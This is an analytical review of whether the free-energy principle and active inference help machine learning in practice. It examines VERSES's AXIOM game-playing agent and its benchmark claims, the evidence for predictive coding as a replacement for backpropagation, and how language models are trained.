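The information gain here concerns the interaction clusters. Heins and colleagues present this as minimising expected free energy. The formula in their main text gives information gain the wrong sign, which would make the agent avoid learning, much like the faulty formula Champion and colleagues tested. The planning algorithm in the appendix adds information gain to the reward, and AXIOM's behaviour fits this algorithm, so the error seems to be only in the printed formula.

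In practice, AXIOM's planner maximises the game's own reward plus a weighted exploration bonus. The weight is 0.1, so ten nats of information count as much as one point of reward. Proponents of the free-energy principle object to setting such weights by hand in reinforcement learning. AXIOM's weight was also set by hand, although it was the same for all ten games.

### Gameworld 10k

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games they created for the test with the help of a large language model. The agent sees the screen, chooses among two to five actions, and gains or loses a point when something good or bad happens. It has 10,000 steps to learn each game, or about 12 minutes of human play.

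The baselines were DreamerV3 and BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster", 2023), which learns without a world model and is one of the most sample-efficient methods for playing Atari games. Both mostly used their published settings. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, across ten runs, of the total reward over 10,000 steps.

| Game | Task | AXIOM | DreamerV3 | BBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | Fly between pipes | −90 ± 19 | −114 ± 20 | −90 ± 5 |
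| Bounce | Play a version of Pong | 27 ± 13 | 14 ± 16 | −1 ± 15 |
| Cross | Cross a busy road | −68 ± 36 | −27 ± 8 | −48 ± 7 |
| Drive | Avoid other cars | −49 ± 4 | −45 ± 6 | −37 ± 6 |
| Explode | Catch falling bombs | 180 ± 30 | 35 ± 59 | 101 ± 13 |
| Fruits | Catch fruit, avoid rocks | 182 ± 21 | 60 ± 7 | 86 ± 15 |
| Gold | Collect coins, avoid dogs | 190 ± 18 | −21 ± 10 | −26 ± 12 |
| Hunt | Collect items, avoid obstacles | 206 ± 20 | 6 ± 9 | 4 ± 12 |
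| Impact | Break bricks with a ball | 189 ± 45 | 168 ± 83 | 122 ± 20 |
| Jump | Jump over obstacles | −55 ± 9 | −55 ± 17 | −96 ± 17 |

AXIOM won by a wide margin on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. Its leads over DreamerV3 on Bounce and Impact could be due to chance. It tied with the better baseline on Aviate and Jump, and came last on Cross and Drive.

Heins and colleagues nevertheless write that AXIOM's average reward was "higher, or on par" in every game. VERSES's *Whitepaper*, written for a non-technical audience, makes the stronger claim that AXIOM exceeded both baselines "across all 10 games". Both statements are wrong about Cross, where DreamerV3 beat AXIOM by 41 points, and Drive, where BBF beat it by 12. Given the spread of the runs, neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

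The four large wins are still impressive. Heins and colleagues gave the baselines 100,000 steps on two of those games. On Hunt, BBF eventually matched AXIOM's performance at 10,000 steps, while DreamerV3 made no measurable progress. On Gold, both baselines improved but levelled off below AXIOM.

AXIOM is also much smaller. The times in the next table are in milliseconds per step on the same type of graphics processor.

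| Agent | Parameters (millions) | Learning | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | 0.3–1.6 | 18 | 252–534 |
| DreamerV3 | 420 | 221 | 823 |
| BBF | 6.5 | 135 | None |

AXIOM takes less time per step than DreamerV3 but more than BBF, which does not plan. The size comparison slightly overstates AXIOM's advantage, because DreamerV3 also comes in much smaller versions. But DreamerV3's developers found that larger versions need less data to learn, so using a large one was fair to DreamerV3 when comparing scores.

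Heins and colleagues also changed the colours or shapes of all the objects halfway through training. AXIOM coped well with new shapes, but new colours often lowered its score until it learned that the recoloured objects behaved like the old ones. Neither change affected BBF, although VERSES advertises AXIOM's resilience to such changes as an advantage over neural networks. Heins and colleagues suggest that BBF had not yet learned enough for the change to matter.

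Because AXIOM's model is readable, the researchers could make a fix that would be difficult in a neural network. They set it to ignore colour when identifying objects, and its score no longer fell in games where shape was enough to tell objects apart, such as Explode.

### What information gain contributed

Heins and colleagues ran three altered versions of AXIOM. The first left out information gain, and the second did not merge clusters. In the third, the researchers set by hand the distance at which objects interact, to suit the game, so AXIOM did not have to learn it.

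| Game | Full AXIOM | No information gain | No merging | Distance set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −71 ± 16 | −87 ± 12 | −76 ± 13 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | 8 ± 19 | 8 ± 3 | 34 ± 12 |
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −7 ± 3 | −34 ± 25 | −18 ± 21 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −32 ± 2 | −67 ± 3 | −22 ± 4 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 190 ± 16 | 165 ± 14 | 234 ± 16 |
| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 200 ± 20 | 141 ± 19 | 209 ± 19 |
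| Gold | 190 ± 18 | 207 ± 17 | 45 ± 15 | 189 ± 16 |
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 216 ± 11 | 48 ± 13 | 231 ± 28 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 181 ± 72 | 197 ± 21 | 192 ± 9 |
| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −43 ± 26 | −45 ± 5 | −38 ± 25 |

Without information gain, AXIOM's mean score rose in eight games and fell in two, Bounce and Impact. Some of these differences are small, so it is worth checking them against the variation between runs. With ten runs of each version, the standard error of a difference is √((s₁² + s₂²)/10), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. A standard test (Welch's t-test) then gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the term had no effect:

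| Game | Change without information gain | Standard error | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | +61 | 11.4 | Below 0.1% |
| Drive | +17 | 1.4 | Below 0.1% |
| Gold | +17 | 7.8 | About 4% |
| Bounce | −19 | 7.3 | About 2% |

Information gain clearly lowered the score on Cross and Drive and made no clear difference on the other eight games. A comparison of ten games will often produce, by chance, one or two results as strong as those on Gold or Bounce.

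On Cross, AXIOM scored higher without information gain (−7) because it stopped trying to cross the road after a few collisions and so almost stopped losing points. An agent that stood still from the start would have outscored every agent in the tables. Information gain kept the full version exploring, as intended, but the agent kept walking into cars, partly because collisions counted as informative under its model.

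Merging made this worse. Once AXIOM had merged all its clusters for moving up the road safely, that movement was familiar everywhere on the road, and cars offered more novelty. With merging turned off, each unvisited part of the road was still new, so the agent was drawn towards the far side and its score rose from −68 to −34.

Gameworld 10k is also a poor test of the benefits of exploration. The score counts every point lost during learning, so exploring can lower it right away. Nearly everything that matters is visible on the screen, and rewards come immediately after the events that cause them. Heins and colleagues designed the games so that success would not depend on difficult exploration, and they expect information gain to matter more in games that require it. In Explode, information gain influenced the agent's choices only for the first few hundred steps.

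That expectation fits the results of Nuijten and de Vries, whose agent needed the information term to find some of its distant goals. A player in Gold, by contrast, will eventually walk into a coin. AXIOM's success is therefore weak evidence for the term. Without the term, AXIOM had a higher mean than both baselines in nine games, while the full version did so in six.

There is better evidence that merging is important. Without it, AXIOM's score fell from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt, far more than chance could explain. In both games the player moves freely around the screen, so it helps to generalize from one place to all the others. AXIOM merges clusters using Bayesian model reduction, which came from Friston's research programme, so merging is the strongest case in AXIOM of an idea from that programme improving an agent. But the general idea of merging clusters is older.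 By 2000, Naonori Ueda, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues had published an algorithm that splits and merges the clusters of a mixture model.

### The built-in assumptions about objects

AXIOM has a good deal of prior knowledge about its environment built in. It assumes that the screen contains separate objects, each with one colour and a simple shape, that they move in piecewise linear paths, and that each is affected only by the nearest object within a certain distance. It also allows for objects that leave the screen and return.

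The games follow nearly the same rules. VERSES's blog post *AXIOM* lists the template for Gameworld 10k: single-coloured shapes, piecewise linear motion, interactions only at close range and at most one per frame, and rewards at the moment of the interaction. The post says that AXIOM's success "stems precisely from this alignment" between the agent's assumptions and the process that generates the games. A later paper, *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025), also describes AXIOM's assumptions as suited to arcade games.

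DreamerV3 and BBF had to learn from pixels that the games contain objects. This could explain most of their disadvantage on Gold and Hunt, where an agent that can already tell a player from a coin has little left to learn. Giving AXIOM one more piece of prior knowledge, an interaction distance set by hand, raised its mean score in nine of the ten games.

Supporters can reply that Bayesian agents are supposed to start with knowledge from their designers. AXIOM also learns for itself how many objects a game contains, how they move and which ones are dangerous, and the same built-in assumptions work for Pong, Breakout and a driving game. Heins and colleagues compare these assumptions to the expectations about objects that psychologists have found in infants. Convolutional neural networks have built-in assumptions too, since they look for the same patterns everywhere in an image, and researchers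 don't discount their success for that reason.

The results are good evidence for AXIOM as engineering. They show that an agent can learn very quickly from little data if its Bayesian model can grow within the right constraints. They give less support to active inference, because AXIOM without information gain is roughly a reinforcement learner with the same model, and that version did at least as well overall as the full one. A fuller comparison would vary the model and the planning objective separately.

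Heins and colleagues discuss several other object-based reinforcement learning agents, including OC-STORM, which finds objects with a pretrained vision model. They did not use any of these agents as baselines, so their results cannot show whether AXIOM is better than other object-based agents.

The assumptions also limit the tasks to which AXIOM can be extended. DreamerV3 was tested on more than 150 tasks, including collecting diamonds in Minecraft, where few things are single-coloured shapes. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that people engineered AXIOM's assumptions and that future agents should discover their own. VERSES has illustrated a possible extension in which a second layer of the object model groups coloured parts into whole objects, but the tests on Gameworld 10k did not use it.

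### Soothsayer's check

Before releasing AXIOM, VERSES had the data science consultancy Soothsayer Analytics audit the code, mathematics and results. Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025) call their report, *Verses’ AXIOM*, an independent validation. However, its title page lists Agrawal as a research assistant at VERSES, and the report does not state who paid for the work.

Soothsayer reran AXIOM and DreamerV3, but not BBF, ten times on each game. AXIOM had the higher average score in seven games and DreamerV3 in three: Cross (−29 against −67), Drive (−39 against −49) and Impact (204 against 188). The report describes DreamerV3's advantage on Drive and Impact as within 1%, which does not match these scores.

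AXIOM's new averages were within one point of the original ones in eight games, which is suspiciously close. On Impact, two separate sets of ten runs would typically differ by 15 or 20 points, but these differed by one and had equal standard deviations. DreamerV3's averages varied by a more normal amount. Soothsayer probably reused the original random seeds for AXIOM. If so, its rerun usefully confirms that the code produces the published numbers, but adds little evidence about how AXIOM performs in fresh runs.

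The measurements of learning speed are less reliable. Soothsayer recorded how many steps it took for each agent's moving average reward to reach a target on each game. Three DreamerV3 runs reached the target for Gold after an average of 27 steps, although DreamerV3 finished the game with an average total of −18. Those runs must have picked up a few coins by luck at the start.

Soothsayer's timings also suggest that AXIOM's speed advantage is smaller than VERSES (2025) claimed in the headline of its press release, which said that AXIOM learns 39 times faster than DreamerV3. According to the whitepaper, AXIOM needed 3,175 steps to become competent and DreamerV3 needed 24,207, a ratio of 7.6. The figure of 39 is a ratio of graphics-processor time, so each AXIOM step would have to take about a fifth as long as a DreamerV3 step. In Soothsayer's tests, the average AXIOM step took slightly less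 than half as long (475 milliseconds, compared with 1,027). With these timings, which may include some overhead, AXIOM would be about 16 times faster. The timings that Heins and colleagues give for planning with 512 sequences imply a similar figure of 14, and either would still be a large advantage on these games.

### Atari, Mastermind and robots

In its 2024 plan, VERSES promised results on benchmarks that other people had designed. One was Atari 100k, in which an agent has 100,000 steps to learn each of 26 Atari games. VERSES expected to publish competitive results in open-access papers by the end of 2024 and then to match or beat the best methods with a tenth of the data. It also planned to enter Melting Pot, a contest for groups of agents.

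In June 2025, VERSES added a note to the plan saying it had kept its promises, followed by a list of announcements. The list includes two posts from January 2025 about human-level Atari play, but nothing about Melting Pot. VERSES's research page has no paper devoted to the Atari results. Four months after those posts, Heins and colleagues described Atari as a domain for future work, once agents could discover their own assumptions.

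VERSES designed new games because researchers cannot easily change the rules of an Atari game to test how an agent adapts, and because some Atari games behave oddly. In *Kaboom!*, for example, the penalty for a missed bomb arrives long after the miss. But working out which earlier event caused a late reward is one of the main problems that reinforcement learning is meant to solve. By removing this problem, VERSES made Gameworld 10k easier to interpret but less informative about whether AXIOM could compete on Atari.

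VERSES also chose a stranger contest, the game Mastermind, in which one player picks a secret sequence of coloured pegs and the other makes guesses and learns how many pegs are right. The company announced in December 2024 that its commercial product, Genius, had outperformed an OpenAI large language model at the game, and in February 2025 that Genius had outperformed DeepSeek R1, also a large language model.

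Information gain suits Mastermind very well, since a good guess is one whose answer rules out many codes. But the usual version has only 1,296 possible codes, so a short program can list them all and cross out those that contradict the answers so far. Donald Knuth showed in 1977 that such a program never needs more than five guesses. The language models were therefore weak baselines. Beating them illustrates that a general language model of that period could be a poor tool for a well-defined logical problem, but it does not show that Genius is better than conventional software.

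The robot result is more promising because Meta, not VERSES, developed the benchmark. In this benchmark, Habitat, a simulated robot moves around a home and rearranges objects. In July 2025, Corrado Pezzato and colleagues at VERSES described a system in which one active-inference model chooses among skills, such as moving to a place or picking something up, and another controls the robot's whole body. If a skill fails, the robot can try again or choose another. VERSES reports that the system outperformed existing methods without prior training.

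This result is stronger evidence than a win on Gameworld 10k, because the tasks are long and VERSES did not write their rules. But a robot that needs no training must get its knowledge from its designers, including how its joints move and what each skill achieves. Competing systems that learn those things from experience start with less knowledge. As with AXIOM, the result is more direct evidence for careful modelling than for choosing plans by expected free energy.

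*From Pixels to Planning* (Friston et al., 2024) introduced renormalising generative models, a more general attempt to replace deep networks. Each level summarises small groups of states from the level below, so that patches of pixels become shapes and short movements become longer events. VERSES presents this as a way to learn a single hierarchy for both perception and planning. The paper demonstrated the models on images, video, music and simple games resembling Atari, mostly to illustrate what they can do rather than to compare them with the best methods for each task. AXIOM later made practical use of this work by adapting the paper's method for adding hidden states into a rule for adding clusters.

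### The search for outside evidence

VERSES said in June 2025 that it had submitted the AXIOM paper to a leading machine-learning conference. Eighteen months later, neither a conference version nor any reviews appear to be public, and the only published rerun seems to be Soothsayer's. Other academic researchers could also rerun AXIOM, since VERSES released the games under a permissive licence and the code under an academic research licence, with instructions for running it on an ordinary graphics processor. VERSES has since closed its AI research, which makes further work by the original team less likely.

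François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks for general reasoning, told the magazine *WIRED* that the work on AXIOM was "very original" and that he wanted more researchers to explore alternatives to large language models (quoted in VERSES, 2025). His remarks are respectable support for the direction of the research, but he was not reporting a test of the agent.

Chollet's latest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, would provide one. It puts an agent in unfamiliar interactive environments and compares the number of actions it takes with the number a person needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once Astra understands how an environment works, it generally acts about as efficiently as people. VERSES does not appear to have published a score.

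A comparison with Astra would need care, because Astra has learned from an enormous amount of human text, while AXIOM starts each game with only its assumptions about objects. But ARC-AGI-3 would test AXIOM's information-gain term far better than Gameworld 10k does, because players get no instructions and have to work out the goal as well as how to reach it.

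## Predictive coding as a way to train neural networks

Proponents of the free-energy principle also propose predictive coding as a replacement for backpropagation. Small image classifiers trained with it are as accurate as those trained with backpropagation. In June 2026 a team came within 1.5 percentage points of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million photographs. But that run took twelve times as long, and nobody has yet shown a practical advantage on ordinary computers. The best remaining argument for the method is that special hardware might do the extra computation efficiently.

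### How the network learns

Backpropagation needs two passes through a network. The forward pass turns an input into an output, one layer at a time. The backward pass starts from the error at the output and goes back through the layers one at a time, computing how each weight contributed to that error.

Predictive coding has no separate backward pass. Instead, the activity of each layer can differ from the value that the previous layer predicts for it. Let h_k be the activity of layer k, and let f_k(h_{k−1}) be the prediction that the previous layer makes using its weights. The network has an energy, which is half the sum of all the squared prediction errors:

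E = ½ Σ_k ‖h_k − f_k(h_{k−1})‖²

To train on one example, the algorithm fixes the first layer to the input and the last layer to the correct answer. It then works in two phases:

1. **Settling.** The weights stay fixed while the activities of the layers in between move downhill on E in small steps. Each layer responds to two errors: the one between its activity and the prediction it receives, and the one in the layer that it predicts.
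2. **Learning.** The activities stay fixed while every weight changes once to lower E. In the simplest networks, the change is the error of the neuron that the weight feeds, multiplied by the activity of the neuron it comes from.

Both phases use only information from neighbouring layers. Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, call E the variational free energy. They assume that each layer's activity has a bell-curve distribution around its prediction, with a variance of 1. The negative log probability of all the activities together is then E plus a constant. The guess q is a single best value for each activity.

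When the trained network classifies a new image, nothing fixes its last layer, so every activity can match its prediction exactly, which brings E to zero. Computing these activities is the same as running an ordinary forward pass.

### One update worked by hand

*Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (Seely and Gould, 2026) compares the two methods on a chain with one hidden neuron and two weights. Suppose the input x is 1, the correct output y is 1, and the weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1. In the forward pass, the hidden activity and the output are both 0.5, so the output is 0.5 too low.

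Backpropagation changes w₂ in proportion to the output error times the hidden activity, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It changes w₁ in proportion to the output error times w₂ times the input, which is 0.5.

Predictive coding fixes the output at 1, which leaves the energy

E = ½(h − 0.5)² + ½(1 − h)²

The hidden activity h starts at 0.5. With a step size of 0.25, it moves to 0.625, then 0.6875, and settles at 0.75, halfway between the value predicted from the input and the value that would produce the correct output. The error is now 0.25 at both the hidden neuron and the output.

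| | Backpropagation | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activity during learning | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Change to w₁ (times the learning rate) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Change to w₂ (times the learning rate) | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

Both methods increase both weights, but in different proportions, so adjusting the learning rate cannot turn one update into the other. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) gives a formula for the difference. In a linear network, the settled energy equals the squared-error loss divided by a number that depends on the weights. For this chain that number is 1 + w₂² = 2, which matches the loss of 0.125 and the settled energy of 0.0625. Predictive coding therefore follows the gradient of a rescaled version of the loss that backpropagation uses.

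### What it owes to the free-energy principle

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed predictive coding as a model of the visual cortex in 1999, six years before Friston derived a version of it from free energy. In their model, higher areas of the cortex predict the activity of lower ones. In 2017, James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz reversed the predictions, so that they run from an image to its label, and trained classifiers this way.

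The same energy can be derived without the free-energy principle. As Seely and Gould explain, training a network means minimising the output error while requiring every activity to equal its prediction. Replacing that requirement with a penalty for breaking it gives this energy. Miguel Carreira-Perpiñán and Weiran Wang published a training method that uses it in 2014, aiming to spread the computation over several processors.

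The machine-learning version also leaves out the part of Friston's theory in which the brain gives more weight to errors it expects to be reliable. Pinchetti and colleagues fix every variance at 1, so all errors get equal weight.

The principle influenced the people who developed the method. Bogacz wrote a tutorial on the free-energy framework in the same year as his paper with Whittington. VERSES helped to fund the 2024 benchmark and employed one of its authors. Without Friston, fewer people would probably have worked on predictive coding, but the algorithm predates the principle and does not depend on it.

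### When it becomes backpropagation

Researchers know several conditions under which predictive coding gives nearly or exactly the same updates as backpropagation:

- **Fixed predictions.** Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, shows that predictive coding can closely approximate backpropagation in networks of any structure. The predictions have to keep their forward-pass values while the errors settle, which takes many steps.
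- **Weak nudging.** Instead of fixing the output to the correct answer, the algorithm moves it slightly in that direction and divides the resulting weight changes by the strength of the nudge. In the example above, a strength of 0.01 gives changes of 0.490 and 0.2475, close to backpropagation's 0.5 and 0.25. The match becomes exact as the strength approaches zero.
- **Wide networks.** Innocenti and colleagues proved that, in linear networks with suitably scaled layers, the difference between the two updates shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width.
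- **Accumulated errors.** Seely and Gould give each layer a running total of its past prediction errors, which gradually pushes the activities back to their forward-pass values. In linear networks, the totals converge to exactly the signals that backpropagation would have sent. In the example, h returns to 0.5 and the total reaches 0.5.

These results matter to neuroscientists because they suggest how a brain might get the same result as backpropagation without a backward pass. They are less useful to an engineer with a graphics processor. Two methods that make identical updates produce identical networks, so when predictive coding matches backpropagation exactly, it can't be more accurate or need less data, and it is slower. Any advantage in learning has to come from differences between the two methods' updates, and Seely and Gould acknowledge that these differences disappear when their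 method converges.

### The 2024 benchmark

Before 2024, researchers mostly tested predictive coding on small tasks of their own choosing and seldom compared results. Pinchetti and colleagues set up common tasks and tested six variants of the algorithm. The table gives the percentage of test images that the best variant classified correctly, followed by the best result for backpropagation. VGG-5, VGG-7, VGG-9 and ResNet-18 are image networks, and the number in each name is its number of layers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny colour pictures in 10 and 100 categories. Tiny ImageNet has slightly larger pictures in 200 categories.

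| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 89.5 / 89.4 | 67.2 / 66.3 | 46.4 / 44.9 |
| VGG-7 | 88.4 / 89.9 | 64.8 / 65.4 | 41.2 / 46.1 |
| VGG-9 | 87.2 / 90.0 | 60.7 / 65.5 | 41.6 / 45.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.4 / 93.2 | 29.5 / 72.3 | 16.0 / 58.0 |

Predictive coding matched backpropagation in networks with five layers, did slightly worse with seven and nine, and did far worse with 18. The 18-layer network, ResNet-18, was the best of these networks when trained with backpropagation but the worst with predictive coding. The growing gap is a serious problem because adding layers is one of the main ways to improve a network. The comparison also slightly favors predictive coding, since it uses the best of six predictive coding variants and the best of only two versions of backpropagation.

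Part of the cause is that errors spread poorly from the output to the earlier layers. Even in a three-layer network, Pinchetti and colleagues found that the energy near the input could be a million times smaller than at the output, which left the early layers with almost nothing to learn from. Larger settling steps evened out the energy but made the network less accurate.

Predictive coding was also slower. One pass through Tiny ImageNet with VGG-7 took 55 seconds, compared with 8 seconds with backpropagation, even though the benchmark's software was much faster than an earlier library.

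Predictive coding did better at compressing and reconstructing images. On photographs of faces, the best variant had a reconstruction error of 0.0013, compared with 0.0033 for a standard autoencoder trained with backpropagation. It also needed only half as many layers, because it finds the code for an image by settling and so needs no encoder. However, it has to settle again for every new image.

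### Networks with more than 100 layers

Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, found two reasons why deep predictive-coding networks fail. As networks get deeper, the energy forms long, narrow valleys in which downhill steps make very slow progress. The activities in the forward pass also shrink towards zero or grow out of control, so settling starts from a poor initial state. They could not find a way to fix both problems at once, but they fixed the second by multiplying each layer's output by a constant that depends on the network's width and depth, a technique others had developed for backpropagation.

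This was enough to train networks with 128 layers, which the researchers believe nobody had done before with a local learning rule. The networks reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Each network used as many settling steps as it had hidden layers. Learning rates tuned on a small network also worked on larger ones, which saves a lot of the computation needed to search for good rates.

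The extra depth did not improve accuracy, however. In the 2024 benchmark, networks with three hidden layers scored just over 98% on MNIST and almost 90% on Fashion-MNIST. μPC showed that predictive coding can train very deep networks, but not that these networks benefit from their depth, as networks trained with backpropagation do on harder tasks.

Seely and Gould found a way to make errors spread faster. In ordinary predictive coding, the error signal spreads like heat, so covering twice the distance takes about four times as many steps. Their method uses running totals, which make the signal travel like a wave, so twice the distance takes only twice as many steps. After one pass through Fashion-MNIST, a narrow 64-layer network scored 62% when trained with predictive coding, 75% with their method and 76% with backpropagation.

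Their method did less well on ResNet-18, the network that had failed in the benchmark:

| Dataset | Predictive coding | With running totals | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55.9% | 74.2% | 90.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 19.7% | 44.9% |

These figures for ordinary predictive coding are close to those Pinchetti and colleagues had found for the standard algorithm, so the failure does not seem to come from one team's software or settings.

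### ImageNet

In the largest test so far, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier trained a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories (*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, 2026). The nudging method comes from equilibrium propagation, which Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017. In the centred version, the algorithm nudges the output towards the correct answer, then away from it, and compares the two settled states. In the random version, it picks one of the two directions for each image.

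The table gives error rates on test images, so lower is better. The top-5 error is the percentage of images for which the correct category is not among the network's five best guesses.

| Training method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Time on one A100 processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 32.4% | 12.2% | 36 hours |
| Predictive coding, centred nudging | 33.8% | 13.2% | 18 days |
| Predictive coding, random nudging | 34.7% | 14.0% | 10 days |

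This is a big advance over the best earlier predictive-coding results, which were on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with about a thirteenth as many images and a fifth as many categories as ImageNet. The error is also lower than the 15.3% of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, but that is a very old standard. The ten-layer network is also small. Kerjan and colleagues expect that deeper networks would do better but take much longer to settle. They also think that compiling their code would speed it up, so the twelvefold slowdown is probably not inherent to the method.

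The largest task on which predictive coding has fully matched backpropagation is a version of ImageNet with the photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Kerjan and colleagues trained a five-layer network on it in 17 hours. The network's average top-1 error over three runs was 60.0%, compared with 59.8% for backpropagation.

Kerjan and colleagues' success is hard to credit to the free-energy principle. When they plotted the energy of the ten-layer network during settling, it often went up. The network was finding a point where the forces on its activities balanced, which need not be an energy minimum. They suggest that their procedure is better understood as a search for such balance points than as energy minimisation. Their result, the best for predictive coding at large scale, also came from using a weak nudge, which brings the updates close to those of backpropagation.

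### Prospective configuration

The main argument that predictive coding could learn better than backpropagation comes from Yuhang Song, Bogacz and colleagues in a 2024 *Nature Neuroscience* paper. They call the settling phase "prospective configuration" because the activities move towards the values they should have after learning, and the weights change only afterwards. In the two-weight example, the hidden neuron's activity rises from 0.5 to 0.75 before either weight changes. They reported that this lets deep networks learn in fewer updates and do better when learning from one example at a time or learning several tasks.

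Song and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day its ear is injured, so it smells the salmon but doesn't hear the water. It should stop expecting the sound but still expect the smell.

The two methods differ even in a small network where one hidden neuron receives the sight of the river and predicts both sound and smell. Every weight and activity starts at 1, and the correct answers are now 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Backpropagation weakens the connection from sight to the hidden neuron, which lowers both predictions. Predictive coding also weakens this connection, but it first lets the hidden activity settle at 0.67. The network then predicts a smell of only 0.67, so the update strengthens the connection to smell, which partly offsets the weaker connection from sight. If the learning rates are set so that one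 update lowers the predicted sound from 1 to 0.85, backpropagation lowers the predicted smell to 0.92, while predictive coding lowers it only to 0.97.

The effect is real, but it is less clear how often it helps. Francesco Innocenti studied the claim about faster learning during the doctorate that produced the thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) and μPC. In *PhD Reflections*, Innocenti calls the experiments behind the claim "highly selected" and notes that other researchers had found the speed-up only with some datasets, networks and optimisers.

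In a 2024 paper, Innocenti and three colleagues investigated why predictive coding can speed up training. The loss of a deep network has flat regions where backpropagation can get stuck for a long time, and settling makes some of them much easier to escape. But this gives a large speed-up only under unusual conditions, such as a deep network without shortcut connections between layers, very small initial weights and a basic optimiser. Innocenti attributes the speed-up that Song and colleagues reported to the unrealistically narrow networks they used.

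Innocenti and colleagues (2026) describe these fast conditions as the only ones in which predictive coding has shown potential benefits over backpropagation, but find that training there becomes unstable as networks get wider or deeper. With the scaling that keeps training stable, the updates turn into those of backpropagation as width grows. The protection against interference should then disappear too, since it also depends on the updates being different from backpropagation's. Bogacz co-authored both this paper and the one on prospective configuration, which makes the negative result more credible.

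This case against predictive coding has gaps. The proofs cover only linear networks, and Innocenti and colleagues say that another way of scaling the layers might be stable without turning into backpropagation. Their experiments with nonlinear networks, including a small language model, agreed with the theory but lasted only 100 training steps, because the deepest networks needed up to 100,000 settling steps per update. Seely and Gould found a possible compromise, which is to let the running totals slowly leak away. The updates then keep much of the prospective effect and most of the similarity to backpropagation. They measured this on untrained networks, so it is still unclear whether it improves learning.

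### Local updates and special hardware

Predictive coding was several times slower than backpropagation in both the 2024 benchmark and the ImageNet test. Local updates would let all the layers change their weights at the same time, whereas in backpropagation each layer has to wait for the error signal from the layer after it. On a graphics processor, however, settling takes up the time that parallel updates would save. Innocenti and colleagues cite an estimate that predictive coding becomes about as fast as backpropagation if the number of settling steps is roughly equal to the number of layers.

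The updates are also less local than they look. During settling, errors travel back through the same weights that carry predictions forward, so each connection has to work in both directions with equal strength. Biological synapses do not do this, and a chip would need extra wiring for it. In a thesis, Millidge tested separate backward weights that learn by their own local rule, and they worked about as well as shared weights on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. But when Millidge relaxed the shared-weight requirement together with two other biologically implausible ones, every network performed worse, and some did hardly better than chance.

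After submitting the thesis, Innocenti wrote that, overall, predictive coding is "at present incapable of providing any practical benefits" over backpropagation. The ImageNet result came later and weakens Innocenti's doubts about whether the method can scale at all. The verdict on practical benefits still holds, because the ImageNet network was slightly less accurate and took much longer to train.

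Innocenti attributes the problem to digital processors, which have to calculate every settling step in turn. A physical system can settle by itself, as a weight on a spring comes to rest. An analogue chip whose voltages or currents settled this way might do this part of the training very quickly and with little energy. Innocenti recommends designing the algorithm and the chip together, and mentions Normal Computing and Extropic as companies working on such hardware.

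Engineers have already trained small physical devices, including networks of resistors, with equilibrium propagation. This is encouraging for equilibrium propagation but weaker evidence for predictive coding, because the devices settle according to their own physics, and their energy is not a sum of squared prediction errors. Kerjan and colleagues, who work at the chip company Rain AI, say it is unclear whether hardware could efficiently reproduce the energy and settling process of their ImageNet network. Even in simulation, the network worked poorly when all its layers settled at once, so they alternated between updating the even-numbered and odd-numbered layers, which is easy in software but less natural for an analogue circuit. They regard predictive coding mainly as a convenient way to test equilibrium propagation on standard networks before trying it on physical ones.

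## Use in industry and the judgement of practitioners

Companies that publish how they train leading AI models do not credit active inference or expected free energy. VERSES, the company that tried hardest to sell active inference, gave up AI research in June 2026, though that is weak evidence against the theory. Work continues in universities and a few small companies, and well-informed insiders mostly regard the practical benefits as unproven. Proponents reply that the field has had very little money. The lack of money helps explain why nobody has built a large active-inference system, but it explains less well why there are few clear results on small problems.

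### How developers train language models

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict each token (often a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text from the tokens before it. The loss is −ln p(next token), so training minimises average surprise. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.25, for example, the loss is 1.39 nats.

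This stage does not use variational free energy, because the model can calculate surprise exactly. It has no hidden state to infer, and the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its words. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise, which is useful only when the exact value is too hard to compute. The success of language models shows how much a system can learn by reducing surprise, but their developers did not need Friston's method to train them. Claude Shannon was already building simple next-word models of English in 1948.

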